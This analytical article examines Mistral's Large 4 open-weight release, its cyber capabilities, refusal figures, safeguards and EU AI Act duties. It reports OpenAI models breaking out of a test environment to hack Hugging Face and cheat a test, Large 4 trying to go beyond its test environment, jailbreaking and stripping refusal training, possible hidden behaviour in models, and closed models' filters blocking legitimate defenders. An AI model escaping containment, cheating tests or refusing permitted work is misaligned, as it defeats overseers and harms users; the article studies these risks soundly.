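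On 22 October, a week before it published the weights of Large 4, Mistral added GLM-5.3-Flash to the models it offers. This Chinese model had tied with Large 4's preview on the Cyber Index. Mistral charges $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for it. One pass through the 10 million lines of bank code in the earlier example would cost $20, compared with $91 for Large 4 at its lower reported price.

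By selling these models, Mistral accepts that a Chinese model on a European company's servers is good enough for some customers. This fits its argument that control depends on who runs the model, but is harder to reconcile with the claim that Europeans also need to have trained it.

A defender of that claim could reply that a Chinese model might contain hidden behaviour, such as overlooking certain flaws, that a bank would struggle to detect. The concern is reasonable, but a French model isn't much easier to inspect. The European Open Source AI Index found no training code for Mistral's previous large model, Large 3, and no information about its training data. A bank that trusts Mistral more is relying mainly on being able to hold a French company to account in a European court.

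### Whether open weights serve defenders best

The best evidence for open weights comes from Hugging Face, an American company that used a Chinese model. In July 2026 some OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the company, whose site now hosts Large 4's weights, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. According to Uren, Hugging Face's staff then tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models. This meant sending the models real attack commands, and their safety filters stopped the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

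The staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own hardware instead. AI agents worked through more than 17,000 recorded events, traced which passwords and keys the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and no sensitive data left the company. This is a single case, but it shows a legitimate defender losing the use of closed models during an emergency.

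Lample's colleague Pierre Stock told Journal du Net that it was crucial to give everyone these defensive abilities, and that nobody could easily cut off access to weights that had been copied all over the internet. Lample said that attackers were already jailbreaking closed models, or tricking them into ignoring their safety rules. The models still refuse requests from honest defenders. In its launch post, quoted in ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, Mistral concluded that defenders needed equally capable models without those refusals.

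This argument holds only if vetting cannot solve the problem. Anthropic and OpenAI both relax their restrictions for approved security teams, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did much better on Vals AI's test when it apparently had this kind of approval. A bank that applied early could have access before an attack. But it would still depend on the supplier's judgement, and the supplier or its government could later withdraw the access, whereas neither can take back a downloaded model.

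The argument also holds only if publishing a model helps defenders more than attackers, and people who favour restricted release dispute that it does. AISI lists benefits of open weights, including privacy, low cost and a stable model that no supplier can change. But it warns that a developer who publishes the weights permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, ban users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model.

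A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2 (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (Axios, 2026) reported that underground markets were selling jailbroken and custom models, along with AI hacking services.

Researchers also told Axios that open-weight models were approaching the cyber abilities of the leading closed ones, which gave attackers more options outside monitored services. Both articles appeared months before Mistral published the weights of Large 4, so they are not evidence that attackers use that model. The trade in jailbroken models also suggests that developers' safeguards do not stop determined buyers.

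### Who gets the head start

Much of the dispute is about timing, because defenders find flaws faster than they can repair them. The invented bank has 500 real flaws and teams that can fix 50 a week. If the bank and its attackers get the same model on the same day, half of the flaws will remain after five weeks. If the bank gets the model four months earlier, it can finish its repairs about seven weeks before the attackers get it.

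AISI measured closed models' lead over open ones at four months at the low end. It describes this lead as time for defenders who can use the best closed systems to prepare. Delay matters even for flaws that already have a patch. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly lead to more attacks on systems without the latest fixes.

However, a head start only helps organisations that have the restricted model, and in the spring of 2026 most European banks did not. Restricted release delayed attackers but did not give these banks the tool they needed to use the time well. This is a good objection to how Anthropic and the US government shared out access, but a weaker one to restriction itself, because giving access to more vetted defenders would also have addressed it, and Anthropic has since widened its list.

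Supporters of open weights can also argue that holding back Large 4 would achieve little, because attackers already have Chinese models that are about as good. Uren (2026) reported in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, no longer appeared to believe they could keep these abilities from malicious users. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* argues that AI companies' guardrails will fail in the long term because smaller and cheaper open models exist.

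But every developer can use this argument, and if each one publishes because the others have, nobody holds back. The argument also weakens the case for Large 4's benefits, since defenders can download the Chinese models too.

But some banks will reject a Chinese model for political or security reasons, and criminals are unlikely to care where a model comes from. A European open-weight model of similar ability may therefore help defenders more than attackers. This would no longer hold if Mistral published a model clearly better than the Chinese ones at writing exploits, because attackers would gain something new.

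Mistral seems to accept a limit on open release. It published Large 4 but reserved the cyber variant for selected partners. It may have done this partly to protect a product it wants to sell, but the vetting and contracts suggest that it also sees a risk in publishing its most capable security model.

### Mistral's safeguards

According to Arab 48, Mistral acknowledged in its risk assessment that Large 4 could help some users carry out real cyberattacks. To reduce this risk, it trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitors its hosted service, and limits the cyber variant by contract.

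The company's main figure is a 96.6% refusal rate, which it says is the highest of any open-weight model. Le Café du Geek describes this as the share of malicious cyber requests that Large 4 refuses, but *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* reports that it is an average over the JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm tests. These tests cover many kinds of harmful request besides cybercrime, so Large 4's refusal rate for cyberattacks alone could be higher or lower.

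Even for the unmodified model, the remaining 3.4% matters because people can try again. If each attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an even chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, and the model may refuse some requests every time. Still, a bank cannot tell from a per-request rate how often a persistent attacker would fail.

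The figure also doesn't count refusals of legitimate requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100% and be useless to defenders. Mistral wants Large 4 to help defenders attack their own systems and to refuse the same help to criminals, but the two may send identical requests. In BB Arena's test, where models had to break into practice systems, Large 4 refused nothing. This was appropriate for a test, and it suggests that Large 4 will carry out attacks that it classes as legitimate.

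The refusal rate applies only to the version of the model that Mistral published. AISI says that people with access to a model's weights can often easily reverse its refusal training. The rate is still of some use in judging the risk of casual misuse, such as by a curious employee with an unmodified copy, but of very little use for a capable criminal group, which can change the model or use a copy that somebody else has changed.

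Mistral also cannot monitor how people use downloaded copies on their own computers, so it adjusts its protections using what it sees on its hosted service. Its usage policy forbids customers to create malware, exploit vulnerabilities or bypass safety filters, according to ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Usage Policy*. Mistral can close the account of a customer who breaks these rules, but someone running a downloaded copy needs no account.

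Mistral set no minimum standard for safety controls on its earlier Medium 3.5 model and let users decide which controls were adequate, according to ConductAtlas' *Mistral Medium 3.5 Model Card*.

The limits on the cyber variant are easier to enforce, because Mistral knows who its partners are. A company such as Orange Cyberdefense would risk its reputation and its contract by testing systems without permission. Mistral has not said whether partners hold copies of the variant. If they do, its safety also depends on how well they protect those copies, because the contract would not bind someone who stole one.

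According to Cybernews, Stock also told Reuters that Large 4 had tried to go beyond its testing environment, and that Mistral had expected this and prevented it. It's hard to know how serious this was without more detail, since the model might have requested a blocked web page or tried to break out of the environment. Stock's statement shows that Mistral watches for such behaviour, but it is not evidence that Mistral's barriers would hold against a determined attempt.

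A bank needs to run Large 4 in a separate, secure environment. A bank that lets it search for flaws will give it tools to run programs and perhaps attack test systems. If the test network connects to the live payment system, a mistake could do real damage. The attack on Hugging Face shows that even a leading AI company can fail to contain a model. Rafe Pilling of the security firm Sophos said that advanced models need monitoring and controls wherever they come from, according to The Geek.

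### What the EU AI Act requires of Mistral

The AI Act sets two levels of duties for developers of general-purpose models. Article 53 covers all of them, while Article 55 applies only to models with "systemic risk", as the European Commission explains. Under Article 53, a developer must:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request
- give information to companies that build the model into their own products
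- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless they pose systemic risk. Large 4 might not qualify, because companies need a separate licence to sell access to it.

Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must also test it, including by having people attack or misuse it, and assess and reduce those risks. It must report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so belongs in this group, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the Commission but can argue that its model should be an exception.

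Mistral's public figures allow a rough estimate. Each of its 3,800 Nvidia processors can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second at 16-bit precision, and two months is about 5.2 million seconds. At full speed, the total would be:

3,800 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 5.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 4.9 × 10²⁵

This training run would have passed the threshold at about 20% of full speed. No run reaches full speed, but large ones commonly exceed 20%, and Mistral then trained the model for another three weeks. Large 4 is therefore probably above the threshold, though the estimate could be wrong if Mistral used only some of the processors for much of the time.

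Mistral AI's governance page for the previous model, *Mistral Large 3.0*, classes that model simply as a "General Purpose AI Model". Large 4 is larger, so this does not settle its status.

Mistral has signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can use to show that they comply. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers of these models must examine risks including cyber offence, write a framework for managing them, and report on each model to the AI Office. They have to publish summaries of these documents only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

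It isn't clear whether Mistral has published such documents for Large 4. It has disclosed its conclusion that the model could help with real attacks, but that is much less than a report explaining how it tested the model and why it judged the remaining risk acceptable. Its governance page offers downloadable documentation for Large 3. Mistral may have given the AI Office a full report on Large 4, so the lack of a well-known public one does not show that it has broken the law. But a bank deciding whether to use the model cannot rely on a report it hasn't seen, and should ask Mistral for one.

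Some of the Act's duties are also poorly suited to open-weight models. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) found significant gaps in how the Act and the Code deal with them. The Code calls for developers to keep checking whether their safeguards work, but Mistral cannot check copies on other people's computers. It can investigate a serious incident and improve the next version, but the old one remains in circulation.
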